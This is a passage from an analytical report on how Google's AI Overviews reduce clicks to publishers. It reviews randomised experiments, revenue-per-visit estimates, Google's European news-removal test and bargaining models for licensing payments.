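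The study does not measure visits, and a community can attract more comments while fewer people read it. The estimated effect of AI Overviews would also include anything else that affected general and adult communities differently after August 2024. American users had already had AI Overviews for three months by then, so the baseline is not entirely free of them. Reddit is also unusual because it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the sources that AI Overviews cite most often. The findings are good evidence that the effect depends on the kind of content, but they give a newspaper or reference site little reason to expect a gain.

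### Hiding the answer at random

A randomised experiment removes most of these difficulties because it randomly assigns who sees the answer. Agarwal and Sen recruited participants in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their recent history also had to show regular browsing, which screened out people who used their computers mainly to fill in surveys.

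The 1,065 people who qualified installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches, clicks and scrolling on a desktop computer for two weeks. Agarwal and Sen assigned them at random to three groups:

- 396 people saw Google's ordinary results page, including any AI Overview.
- 374 people saw the same page without the AI Overview. The extension removed it as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
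- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches. Google showed an AI Overview, or would have shown one without the extension, on about 42 percent of them. The share was 43 percent in one group and 41 percent in the other, so hiding the Overviews does not seem to have changed what people searched for. The table gives the results from the April 2026 draft.

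| Average per search | AI Overview searches, answer visible | AI Overview searches, answer hidden | Other searches, ordinary page | Other searches, extension hiding answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on Google's own links | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

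AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38 percent. The last two columns are a check, covering searches where the extension had nothing to hide. The two groups behaved almost alike on those searches, as expected if hiding the AI answers caused the difference elsewhere. PPC Land dates the first draft to April 3 and the latest revision to June 17. At a seminar in July, Agarwal (2026) presented the revised results from *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, which show a 39.8 percent loss of clicks and a 34.5 percent rise in zero-click searches.

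The table also shows that a simple comparison of searches would have misled only slightly. People who saw Google's ordinary page made 0.38 clicks per search with an AI Overview and 0.63 per search without one, a gap of 40 percent. The true effect in the same draft is 38 percent, so Google's choice of which searches get an AI Overview explains very little of the gap in this sample. The simple comparison may be much more biased for a weather site or a particular set of keywords.

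Clicks on advertisements did not change, which suggests that AI Overviews reduced visits to publishers without reducing Google's advertising clicks. But people rarely clicked an advertisement on these searches, and Agarwal and Sen warn that their sample may be too small to detect modest effects.

Where the AI Overview came first on the page, people made 0.32 clicks with the answer visible and 0.60 with it hidden. Where Google had placed the answer lower down, they made 0.68 with it visible and 0.69 with it hidden. These figures do not prove that moving an AI Overview down the page would restore the clicks, because Google decides where each answer goes and may place answers lower on searches where people want a website. Testing this would require varying the position at random.

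The publishers at the top of the ranking lost the most. When an AI Overview came first, the top organic result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the Overview was hidden. Hiding AI Overviews added about 0.18 clicks per search among people aged 37 or under and 0.32 among older people. The effect was also larger among people who had said they were comfortable with AI tools. Gender and race made no clear difference.

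In a final survey, both groups gave Google nearly the same ratings, about 4 out of 5, for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 90 percent of participants completed the survey, after Agarwal and Sen had paid them and told them that their answers would not affect the payment. Radsch's headline claims that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing", but a survey of general impressions cannot establish that. Given these ratings, the burden is still on Google to show a benefit that users did not report.

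The experiment is also limited because it was short and used paid participants on desktop computers. The loss is probably larger on phones, where an AI Overview can fill the whole first screen, but the study did not observe phone searches. Agarwal and Sen also hid the answers from individuals while Google and publishers carried on as before. Their estimate therefore measures how readers react, but not how publishers might respond, such as by writing less of what AI Overviews replace.

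People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 for people who saw the ordinary page and 0.64 for people whose AI Overviews were hidden. These averages cover all searches, including those with no AI Overview. The AI Mode figure is harder to interpret because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so the loss per question could be greater than it looks.

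However, many people in this group uninstalled the extension or added another that brought back a plain list of links. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode less than those who left, and even they rated Google at only about 3 out of 5. The study also forced AI Mode on every search, whereas people normally choose when to use it. Agarwal and Sen call the results exploratory. The results suggest that AI Mode sends fewer readers to websites, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many fewer.

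Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa published a second randomised experiment on August 18, 2026. Its title, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, gives both main results. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, discusses how the findings could affect websites that depend on search. Gleason and Wilson also worked on the earlier observational study of matched queries. Liu's figure of about 40 percent draws on two randomised experiments, so the size of the effect no longer rests on a single sample.

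### Why 40 percent and 5 percent can both be right

The experiments measure the loss on searches that show an AI Overview, while the Wikipedia study measures the loss across all visits from search engines, most of which came from searches that never showed one. The two results can be compared only after adjusting for exposure, the share of searches that show an AI Overview.

About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, Google handles about 90 percent of searches, and an AI Overview removes about 40 percent of clicks. If AI Overviews appeared on a share *x* of the relevant searches, Wikipedia would lose roughly 0.40 × 0.90 × *x* × 0.40 of its traffic. To match the 5.1 percent that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report as the average of their two estimates, *x* would have to be about 36 percent.

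That is high for 2024, given that Chapekis and colleagues found AI Overviews on only 18 percent of searches in March 2025. But Wikipedia's readers often search for facts, and those searches are the most likely to produce an AI Overview. From August 2024 Google also showed AI Overviews in Britain and India, where many people read the English edition. So differences in exposure to AI Overviews can account for most of the difference between 5 and 40 percent, though the loss per search may also differ between Wikipedia and other sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that people who volunteer for an experiment may be more active and knowledgeable than ordinary users.

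The same reasoning converts the experimental result into a loss across all searches. Take 1,000 searches, of which 420 show an AI Overview:

- Without AI Overviews, each search leads to 0.61 clicks, or 610 in total.
- With them, the 420 searches lose 0.61 − 0.38 = 0.23 clicks each, or about 97 in total.
- The loss is 97 ÷ 610, or about 16 percent of all clicks.

The calculation assumes that the other 580 searches also lead to 0.61 clicks each. That seems close, because people in the experiment clicked 0.63 to 0.66 times on those searches, which would lower the estimated loss to about 15 percent. Agarwal and Sen's averages for all searches, 0.52 clicks with AI Overviews and 0.64 without, give a loss of 19 percent. Part of that larger figure comes from a small difference between the groups on searches where the extension had nothing to hide, and that difference is probably due to chance. A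 fair estimate for American desktop searches in early 2026 is a loss of 15 to 19 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often AI Overviews appear, and estimates vary. Chen, Smith and colleagues (2026) found them on 51.5 percent of queries from real users. Agarwal and Sen cite a study by Aral, Li and Zuo that found them on 67 percent of a curated set of queries. The table applies the loss of 0.23 clicks to each figure.

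| Searches with an AI Overview | Where the share comes from | Clicks lost per 1,000 searches | Share of all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | US browsing panel, March 2025 | 41 | 7% |
| 42% | US desktop experiment, early 2026 | 97 | 16% |
| 51.5% | Real-user queries, 2026 | 118 | 19% |
| 67% | Curated queries, 2026 | 154 | 25% |

The lower rows are less certain, because the loss per search may change as Google adds AI Overviews to new kinds of query. Search Engine Journal reports a count by the search analytics firm Ahrefs in which the share of brand-name searches with an AI Overview rose from 61.3 percent in July to 73.3 percent in September 2026. Someone who types the name of a newspaper probably wants that newspaper and may click through whatever the page shows, so applying the 0.23 to such searches could overstate the loss.

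A publisher should estimate its losses using its own exposure, meaning how often AI Overviews appear for the searches that bring it traffic. According to Digiday, in May 2025 they appeared for 40 of the 100 search terms that brought the most traffic to People, the celebrity magazine, and for 21 of the top 100 at The Washington Post. If each term brought equal traffic and the loss per search matched the experiment, People would lose about 15 percent of the visits from those 100 terms and the Post about 8 percent. A few terms bring most of the traffic, so the publisher should weight each term by the visits it would bring without an AI Overview. For terms that have long had one, the best available estimate is the number of visits before the AI Overview appeared, adjusted for changes in how often people search for the term.

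### Testing Google's replies

PPC Land reports that Google has responded to earlier studies by criticising their methods, time frames and choice of queries. These objections are fair for before-and-after figures and vendor-picked keyword lists, but much weaker for a randomised experiment, in which both groups search during the same weeks and type their own queries. Google can still object that paid desktop volunteers are not typical of its users.

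Google also argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. If so, AI Overviews would mostly remove visits in which the reader glanced at a page and left. Suppose, for example, that 100 searches lead to 61 clicks without AI Overviews, and that 30 of those clicks are short visits in which the reader leaves the website almost at once. If the 23 clicks that disappear are all short visits, only 7 of the remaining 38 clicks are short visits, and their share falls from about half to less than a fifth.

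Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports that Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference, in their revised paper, in how many people left a site quickly, how long they stayed, or how often they returned to the search page. The lost visits therefore seem to have been about as good as those that remained. The experiment did not record whether readers subscribed or bought anything, so a publisher that depends on subscriptions should check its own sign-up rates before relying on this result.

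Google also replies that AI Overviews lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks on each search. On the averages above, people who see AI Overviews would have to search about 23 percent more than people who do not (0.64 ÷ 0.52 = 1.23). Participants who saw them made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, only about 5 more than those who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are consistent with anything from about 12 fewer searches to 22 more, and an increase near the top of that range would cancel the loss.

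Counting each person's total clicks is a better test, because the total already includes any extra searches. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made about 16 clicks to outside websites in two weeks, while those whose extension hid it made about 23.5. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across all searches, the totals were about 51 and 60, so AI Overviews reduced a person's visits to websites by about 15 percent, close to the result for 1,000 searches.

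The two-week experiment may have been too short for people to develop new habits. If AI Overviews have gradually led people to search much more, total clicks could have held steady, as Google says they have. But Google would need to show that AI Overviews caused the record number of queries it reports, and that the extra searches lead people to websites as often as the old ones did. It could test this by running the same experiment on its own users, including people on phones, for a year. A regulator can ask for the results.

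## Estimating the money at stake

An accurate count of lost visits does not settle how much money is involved, because people mean three different sums when they talk about the value of publishers' content:

- The publishers' loss is the income they would have earned from visits that no longer happen.
- Google's gain is the extra profit it makes by showing its own answer, compared with the same page without it.
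- The content's contribution is the part of Google's income that depends on having publishers' pages at all.

The passport guide shows that a publisher's loss and Google's gain can be very different amounts. When someone reads the passport fee on the results page instead of visiting the guide, the newspaper loses a few cents. Google may gain nothing on that search if no advertiser has paid to appear there. But if Google could never answer such questions, some people might take their shopping searches elsewhere too, and Google would lose far more than a few cents. Evidence that news earns Google little therefore does not refute a complaint about lost visits.

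### What publishers lose

The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

publishers' loss = visits lost × income per visit

For income per visit, the accounting firm PwC has the most detailed public figures. Google commissioned PwC's *Impact of Global Web Traffic on Revenue of News Publishers* (2024), which covers 218 news publishers in 38 countries in 2021 and 2022. The figures are now history, since they predate AI Overviews. PwC compared each publisher's total revenue with visits to its website, allowing for print circulation, paywalls, national income and online advertising spending. Publishers with 10 percent more visits had about 3.34 percent more revenue. PwC turned that into a value for one visit:

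income per visit = 0.334 × total revenue ÷ total visits

| Type of news publisher | Income per visit (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.06–0.08 |
| In richer countries | 0.08–0.10 |
| In poorer countries | 0.02–0.04 |
| With readers in one town or city | 0.11–0.13 |
| With readers in one region or state | 0.13–0.15 |
| With readers across the country | 0.05–0.07 |
| Subscribers only | 0.12–0.14 |
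| Partly free | 0.06–0.08 |
| Free | 0.04–0.06 |

Suppose a newspaper in a rich country would get 10 million visits a month from Google without AI Overviews, and AI Overviews reduce that by 16 percent, as in the earlier calculation. At 8 to 10 cents each, the 1.6 million lost visits cost the newspaper $128,000 to $160,000 a month, or about $1.5 million to $1.9 million a year.

PwC's global figure implies average revenue of about 21 cents per visit, including print, but with the factor of 0.334, only a third of that is treated as depending on visits. Dividing revenue by visits without this factor would triple the estimated loss. The higher estimate might be more accurate for a website with no print edition and no subscribers, which could lose nearly 10 percent of its revenue if it lost 10 percent of its visits.

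The estimate may be too high for other publishers. PwC mostly compared publishers with each other, and a good newspaper attracts both visitors and subscribers, so the estimate may include income that came from the paper's reputation rather than from visits. Direct visits also made up 41 to 42 percent of the traffic, and a regular reader is probably worth more than someone who arrives from a search to check a date. This kind of comparison can't show that rising traffic "led to" higher revenue, as PwC states.

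The figure also misses people who subscribe long after their first visit, because it includes subscription income only as an average over two years. If one search visitor in 2,000 eventually subscribes and pays $100 in total, that adds 5 cents to the average value of a visit. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that visits also build brand recognition and help publishers learn what their audience wants. A publisher can estimate subscription income from its own records, but these other benefits, which the figure also omits, have no obvious dollar value.

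Valuing lost visits at advertising rates alone would miss even more. Xu and colleagues found advertising on only 27 to 30 percent of the sources that AI Overviews drew on in health, law and government, and travel. Many of those sites earn money from subscriptions or direct sales, which also depend on visits. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but it loses potential donors and editors when it loses visits. PwC's sample contained only news publishers, so its figures are a poor guide for forums and reference sites.

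### What Google gains

An AI Overview may increase Google's income from advertisements on the page and from later searches by users who would otherwise have left. Google's net gain is smaller than this increase, because it pays to generate the answer. It also loses some income when people visit fewer websites, because it sells advertising on many publishers' sites and keeps a share of the revenue.

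In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the rate of advertisement clicks was unchanged at 0.02 per search. This is some evidence against a large immediate gain, but only weak evidence against a small one. Each group made roughly 15,000 searches that triggered an AI Overview, which means about 300 advertisement clicks per group. Two such counts could differ by about 50 by chance alone, so the experiment could have missed a change of around 16 percent. Even 1 percent of Alphabet's quarterly search revenue is more than $600 million.

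Revenue also depends on what advertisers bid for each click, and the experiment did not record what they paid. If AI Overviews helped people decide what they wanted before they clicked, the same number of clicks could be worth more to advertisers.

Google's largest gain from AI Overviews may come from users who would otherwise have switched to a chatbot. Shi and colleagues found that households searched much less after they started using ChatGPT. When someone doesn't switch, Google keeps the advertising revenue from all their searches, including those for shoes and hotels. A two-week experiment could not detect this gain.

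Google can also answer more questions itself without losing advertising space. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews add to that space without replacing any of it, but their sample provides little evidence about the commercial searches that earn Google the most.

The cost of generating answers reduces the gain. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) explains that ordinary search results cost little to serve, while running a language model for every answer is expensive. It also describes research on auctions for advertisements inside generated answers. These could raise Google's income later, so an estimate based on today's pages may soon be out of date.

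### Removing the news and watching revenue

The content's contribution is the hardest of the three sums to measure. The most direct method is to remove the content for some users and see how much Google earns from them. Google did this in eight EU countries, as its director of economics, Paul Liu (2025), reported in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*. (He is not the Liu cited earlier on publishers' controls.)

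From November 14, 2024 to January 31, 2025, Google removed 13,409 European press websites from Search, Discover and Google News for 1 percent of users in Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Croatia. Another 1 percent saw the usual results. Beforehand, Google had run a trial in which neither group saw any change, to check that the two were alike. The main results come from the last four weeks:

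| Measure | Change when Google removed the news | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of web search | −0.77% | −0.97 to −0.58 |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77 to −5.16 |
| Search advertising revenue | +0.02% | −0.48 to +0.52 |
| Discover advertising revenue | −2.03% | −3.16 to −0.91 |
| Revenue from all Google properties, adjusted for margins | −0.03% | −0.49 to +0.43 |

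Paul Liu attributes the gap between users and revenue to the kind of search that disappeared. People used Google less for news but kept using it for the commercial searches that advertisers pay for. Discover lost more users and was still losing them when the test ended, but it contributes little to Google's total revenue.

Google wrote in *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025) that European news has "no measurable impact on ad revenue". That is a fair description of the result, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to about half a percent of search revenue.

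Maher (2025), in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*, collected the objections. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer whose firm is leading a £13.6 billion claim against Google for British publishers, argued that ten weeks was too short for people to abandon a company that has dominated search for 20 years, and that the result only confirms Google's monopoly. David Buttle, a former Financial Times executive, said that people who knew the news was missing might have gone elsewhere. Buttle also objected to counting daily users, because someone who cuts their searches from ten a day to five still counts as a daily user.

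Google replied that revenue mattered, not the number of searches. It added that fewer than 2 percent of searches worldwide are for news and that it earns nothing on the vast majority of them. This answers Buttle's point about daily users, at least for advertising income, but not the point about users' knowledge. Experiments normally keep participants unaware, but if European publishers really withdrew together, users would hear about it and Bing could advertise that it still listed them.

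The experiment also left publications from outside the European Economic Area in the results, and infobae.com, an Argentine news site, was among the websites that gained the most clicks. YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia gained too. The experiment therefore measures what European press sites add when the rest of the web is still available, rather than the value of news as a whole. It also leaves out the value of the same articles for training AI models.

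Even so, this is the strongest evidence on advertising income from news, because it is based on what people did. Google ran 16,871 live experiments in 2023, so it could run this test again for longer, with more of the news removed and AI Overviews on the page.

### Asking users and sharing the revenue

Publishers' estimates are much higher, and two of the best known share a starting point. *The value of journalistic content for the Google search engine in Switzerland* (Johann, Drazilova and colleagues, 2023) is a study by the consultancy FehrAdvice, paid for by the Swiss publishers' association. The researchers showed 1,573 people a page of Google results on a topic then in the news, such as the crisis at the bank Credit Suisse. Half saw the real page, and the others saw a version in which lower-ranked results replaced the media sites.

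People who saw the real page were a little more satisfied, rating it 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9, and 73 percent found their answer compared with 67 percent. When Johann and colleagues asked people to choose, 70 percent preferred Google with journalism. They then calculated a payment for a year:

1. Advertisers spend about 1.1 billion Swiss francs on search advertising in Switzerland, and Google's share of searches is 90.8 percent, which gives 999 million francs.
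2. About 55 percent of searches are for information, which gives 549 million.
3. Seventy percent of people want journalism in their results, which gives 385 million.
4. Publishers should receive 40 percent of that, or 154 million.

With the lowest and highest assumptions at every step, the payment ranges from 99 million to 233 million francs.

The third step is the weakest, because people who prefer results with journalism will not necessarily stop using Google without it. Johann and colleagues have a better measure in their own data. After seeing the version without news, 8 percent fewer people said they would use Google for their next search. Using 8 percent in place of 70 percent reduces the payment to about 18 million francs. Even 8 percent may be too high, because it comes from topics in the news, where journalism matters most.

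The second step is also doubtful. Project DISCO's *The Value of All the News Research That's (Not) Fit to Print*, a post on a technology-industry blog, calls the 55 percent an unverified assertion and objects that the study equates these searches with an interest in journalism. The objection is sound because a search for a recipe is also a search for information. The step also assumes that 55 percent of searches bring in 55 percent of the revenue, but advertisers pay most for searches by people who want to buy something.

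Johann and colleagues based their 40 percent share on markets where Google has competitors. Google passes on 51 to 68 percent of the revenue when it places advertisements on other companies' websites, and Microsoft offers publishers 60 percent for articles on its own news pages. The researchers chose a lower share for search because Google brings many sources together in one place. The Google and Microsoft contracts show that platforms share revenue, but they cover advertisements beside full articles, not beside links to them.

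*Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Google owes US news publishers $10 billion to $12 billion a year. It started from about $56 billion of search advertising in 2022, counted half of searches as searches for information, and applied the 70 percent from the Swiss survey. This attributes 35 percent of search revenue to news, and publishers would get half of that. Because the American estimate uses the Swiss survey's figure, the two estimates do not confirm each other. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, partly funded the work of two of the four researchers.

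Holder and colleagues tested other splits and found that publishers would still be owed $6 billion to $7 billion if they received only 30 percent. But the result depends much more on the share of revenue attributed to news. The next table changes only that share, keeping their 50-50 split and the $56 billion.

| Share of search revenue attributed to news | Basis for the share | Publishers' half, per year |
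|---|---|---|
| 35% | Swiss survey and half of all searches | $9.8 billion |
| 14% | Upper estimate of Australian searches that showed Top Stories | $3.9 billion |
| 8% | Lower estimate of the same | $2.2 billion |
| 2% | Google's upper figure for news searches | $0.6 billion |
| 0.48% | Largest loss within the removal test's confidence interval | $0.1 billion |

The lower rows have problems too. The 2 percent row assumes that news searches earn as much as other searches, which is probably too generous. The last row applies a European result to the United States. The Australian figures come from the country's competition regulator. Holder and colleagues mention them but prefer the survey because they want to know how many people find news indispensable, a question that stated preferences do not answer well.

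Holder and colleagues also wrote that a randomised removal of news would be one direct way to measure its value, but that it was impractical because advertisers would have to choose between two versions of the platform. Google ran its removal test a year later without asking advertisers to choose. Holder and colleagues would also have subtracted the value of the readers Google already sends to publishers, but they could not estimate this reliably for the United States, so their figure is closer to a gross amount than a net one.

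### Prices in licensing deals

Another approach is to look at what platforms actually pay. Holder and colleagues collected past deals that show the scale. The New York Times was reportedly to receive about $100 million from Google over three years, and the Australian media companies Nine and Seven West about 30 million Australian dollars a year each. Holder and colleagues consider these sums far too low, because a platform with market power can pay less than the content is worth.

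Prices can also be higher than what the content adds to revenue. Google has made clear in some cases that its agreements would lapse if a government passed a law requiring payment, so it was probably paying partly for publishers to oppose such laws. The New York Times deal also covered subscriptions and the distribution of content, and the reported total doesn't separate out the money for search.

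Most deals to license content for AI use are confidential, so there are few prices to compare. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), AI companies mostly sign these deals with well-known publishers, which are also the most able to sue. The price paid to such a publisher may include the value of avoiding a lawsuit. Local newspapers are almost absent from this market, so any price for their content would be a guess.

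Deals also differ in the uses they cover. Brookings criticises deals that pay only for grounding, because the underlying model learned to write and reason partly from publishers' work. An analyst should therefore separate payments for training from payments for grounding before comparing two prices, but confidential terms often make that impossible.

### Why removal tests and revenue shares disagree

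A small example explains much of the disagreement. A platform earns 100 if it has at least one of two interchangeable publishers, A and B, and nothing if it has neither. If it loses only one of them, it still earns 100.

Removing one publisher therefore shows a contribution of zero, while removing both shows a joint contribution of 100. Both results are correct, but they imply different payments. Paying each publisher zero ignores that the platform needs one of them. If the publishers jointly receive 100, the platform is left with nothing, although they could not have earned the money without it.

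The Shapley value is a standard way to divide joint income among the parties that earn it. Each party's share is the amount by which income rises when that party joins the others, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Platform adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Platform, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
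| A, platform, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, platform, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, platform | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, platform | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The platform gets 66.7 and each publisher 16.7. A publisher adds value only when it joins after the platform and before its rival, which happens in one of the six possible orders.

The platform's share rises with the number of publishers. With *n* interchangeable publishers, its share is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), because it adds 100 in every order except those in which it comes first. With nine publishers, the platform gets 90 and each publisher gets about 1.1. If the publishers negotiated as a single group, each side would get 50, so the 50-50 split that Holder and colleagues use fits that case.

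Google's removal test falls between the two extremes in the example, because it removed thousands of publishers at once but left many substitutes. A result near zero could mean that news adds little to advertising income, or that the remaining websites were good enough for the time being. Google could tell these explanations apart by removing larger and larger groups of publishers, from one newspaper up to all news from every country.

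Publishers are also easier to replace on some topics than on others. Dozens of sites list the passport fee, but a local paper may have the only account of a council meeting, so a division based on the average publisher would underpay the paper. The Shapley value is only a rule for dividing income. It gives equal weight to every order in which the parties could join, and it requires an estimate of what the platform would earn with each possible group of publishers, but nobody has published such an estimate.

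### Whether less traffic means less content

All these estimates assume that the supply of content stays the same. But if publishers earn less, they may produce less, starting with articles that are only just profitable, and Google's answers could eventually get worse. Suppose an article costs $300 to produce, and the publisher expects 3,500 search visits worth 9 cents each, or $315. If AI Overviews remove 16 percent of the visits, the article brings in about $265 and the publisher has no financial reason to commission it.

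The clearest measured fall in contributions is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that found 25 percent fewer questions within six months of ChatGPT's release. This shows that an AI tool can quickly reduce contributions to a public store of knowledge. But ChatGPT is a separate service, so the fall did not come from search results, and the site may already have answered some of the missing questions. Contributors are also unpaid, so the finding does not show how a business responds to lower income.

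Another study that Zhang and colleagues cite found no comparable decline on Reddit after ChatGPT's release, which its researchers attributed to Reddit's stronger social ties. Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews increased comments on Reddit but had no clear effect on the number of new posts or the number of people posting. New posts measure supply better than comments do, so their study gives no clear evidence that AI Overviews had helped or harmed supply by mid-2025.

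Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that lower traffic could weaken the incentive to create and maintain Wikipedia content, but they measured visits, not edits. Their warning is plausible because editors usually begin as readers. However, losing about 5 percent of search visits might have little effect on editing if the lost readers only wanted to look up a date, since they were unlikely to edit anyway. Comparing the number of new editors on articles with high and low exposure to AI Overviews would test this directly.

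News has the longest record of decline, but much of that decline predates AI. Holder and colleagues show that American newspapers' revenue fell sharply as a share of the economy between 2004 and 2006, and newsroom employment fell as well. By 2023, about 200 American counties had no newspaper and more than 1,500 had only one. These trends show that news production shrinks when income does, but not how much of the decline search engines caused, because advertising and readers were moving online at the same time.

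Some evidence from Australia, however, suggests that publishers spend part of any extra income on reporting. After the country passed a law in 2021 to make platforms negotiate with publishers, payments reached an estimated 200 million Australian dollars a year. Holder and colleagues report hundreds of new jobs in journalism, including 50 at The Guardian's Australian newsroom, though publishers might have created some of those jobs anyway.

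The link from lost traffic to lost income is well supported, but the link from lost income to fewer articles rests mainly on economic reasoning and older cases. Brookings cites a European Parliament study for the claim that creators tend to produce less when they learn that AI companies have used their work without payment. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, by ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank that opposes using competition law to secure payment, treats the older claim that news aggregators live off publishers' investment as largely hypothetical. It accepts that the early evidence on AI Overviews shows a measurable loss of traffic.

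A study that tracked the number of articles and journalists at publishers with different exposure to AI Overviews would help. It might still come too late to serve as a warning, because Google could lose many interchangeable publishers one at a time without its revenue falling.

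## Comparing each side's bargaining position

Google would pay publishers no more for their content than it adds to Google's income. The price also depends on what each side would earn without a deal, which economists call its outside option. A publisher that would lose most of its readers by refusing has to accept terms it would turn down if it could refuse without losing them.

### How a bargain divides the gain

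The standard model of a negotiation comes from the mathematician John Nash. It adds up what the two sides would earn with a deal and subtracts what each would earn without one. The remainder is the gain from the deal, and two equally skilled negotiators split it in half. When one side can pay the other, this payment produces an equal split:

payment to publisher = (platform's gain − publisher's gain) ÷ 2

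Each gain is what the deal is worth to that side before any payment. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the rule also describes a more realistic process, in which two sides take turns making offers and want to settle because they are impatient or because the talks might collapse. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's.

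In this invented example, a publisher earns 60 a month from its ordinary search listings and could earn another 5 from citations in AI answers. The platform gains 10 from listing the publisher and 20 from using its pages in the answers. The AI answers appear whether or not this publisher takes part, so the 60 already accounts for the clicks they take away.

If the publisher can refuse the AI use only by leaving search, the deal is worth 65 to the publisher and 30 to the platform. The formula gives (30 − 65) ÷ 2 = −17.5, so the publisher would pay the platform 17.5. Google doesn't charge for organic listings, so in practice neither side pays. If the publisher can refuse the AI use alone, it keeps the 60 either way. The deal is then worth 5 to the publisher and 20 to the platform, and the platform pays the publisher 7.5.

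| Situation | Publisher's gain | Platform's gain | Formula | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing means leaving search | 65 | 30 | −17.5 | 0 |
| Publisher can refuse only the AI use | 5 | 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Publisher can refuse only the AI use, but other sites can replace it | 5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

When other sites can replace the publisher, the platform can write nearly as good an answer without it, so the publisher's pages add only 2. The publisher still takes part because the citations bring it 5. A payment of zero therefore does not show whether the publisher would lose too much by refusing or is easy to replace.

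Negotiating skill matters too. A payment of 7.5 gives each side 12.5, half of the deal's total gain of 25. A publisher that could secure only a fifth of the gain would get 5, which the citations already provide, so it would receive no money even though its content is worth 20 to the platform.

### What to find out about each side

An analyst needs evidence on four points to replace the invented numbers with real ones.

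| What to establish | Question about the publisher | Question about the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on search visits | How much income would it lose outside search, or with a barer listing? | How many users would leave if search lacked this content? |
| Ease of replacement | How many other sites carry the same information? | How much worse would the answers be without it? |
| Other buyers | Would another AI company pay, and would it pay more for exclusive use? | Do rival answer engines have the content, and on what terms? |
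| Other sources of readers | Could direct visits, newsletters, social media or chatbots make up for lost visits? | Would users go elsewhere to find the content? |

For its January 2026 consultation, the CMA analysed data from 13 news and press publishers. Google Search, including Discover, supplied 37 percent of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. Discover accounted for about 9 percentage points of this. Google disputed the figures and the method. The CMA did not gather more evidence, because it judged that the benefits it had left out of its estimate outweighed any overstatement.

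The formula uses the amount of money a publisher would lose, but the share of its revenue also matters, because a publisher that would run out of cash within months can't hold out for a better offer. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the CMA in 2025 that giving up crawling for Search was "not commercially viable", as Meng Liu reports. Another publisher estimated in an internal document that losing all organic traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscription revenue.

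Before 2026, a publisher could also refuse by removing its snippets, and the best evidence of the effect comes from Google. Google's February 2019 blog post *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive* describes a test of how a proposed European law might affect search results. Google showed some users only web addresses and very short fragments of headlines, without preview images. Every version of the test substantially reduced traffic to news publishers. A moderate version, which showed the publication title, web address and video thumbnails, reduced it by 45 percent. Many users turned to non-news sites, social media and video, and searches on Google increased.

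The CMA considers this display broadly similar to a listing without a snippet. In the example, if the publisher's income fell in line with its traffic, a 45 percent loss of traffic would cut that income from 60 to 33. Agreeing to the AI use would then be worth 27 + 5 = 32 to the publisher and 20 to the platform. The formula gives −6, so the payment is zero.

The experiment has weaknesses. Google published the result to argue against the law, and a large loss helped its case. Google did not say how large or long the test was, and it is unclear whether the test listings kept their headlines, as listings without snippets do. On the other hand, if only one publisher removed its snippets, it might lose more than 45 percent, because readers could choose a rival whose listing still had a description. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because in the example the payment is zero whenever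 refusing costs the publisher more than 15, or a quarter of its search income.

Google's new setting, opened to sites worldwide on August 31, 2026, removes this penalty, as in the case where the payment is 7.5. But refusing could become costly again. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to opt out. If readers move from ordinary listings to citations, so that the publisher earns 40 from listings and 15 from citations, the payment falls to 2.5 unless the AI use also becomes more valuable to the platform. AI Mode has no ordinary list of results, so a publisher that refuses the AI use earns nothing there.

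Chatbots are so far a weak alternative source of readers. Shi and colleagues found, using American desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025, that people went on to visit an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1 percent of Google queries. The gap was 29 percentage points after adjusting for differences between households and weeks. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during that period, compared with about a tenth of those that used Google.

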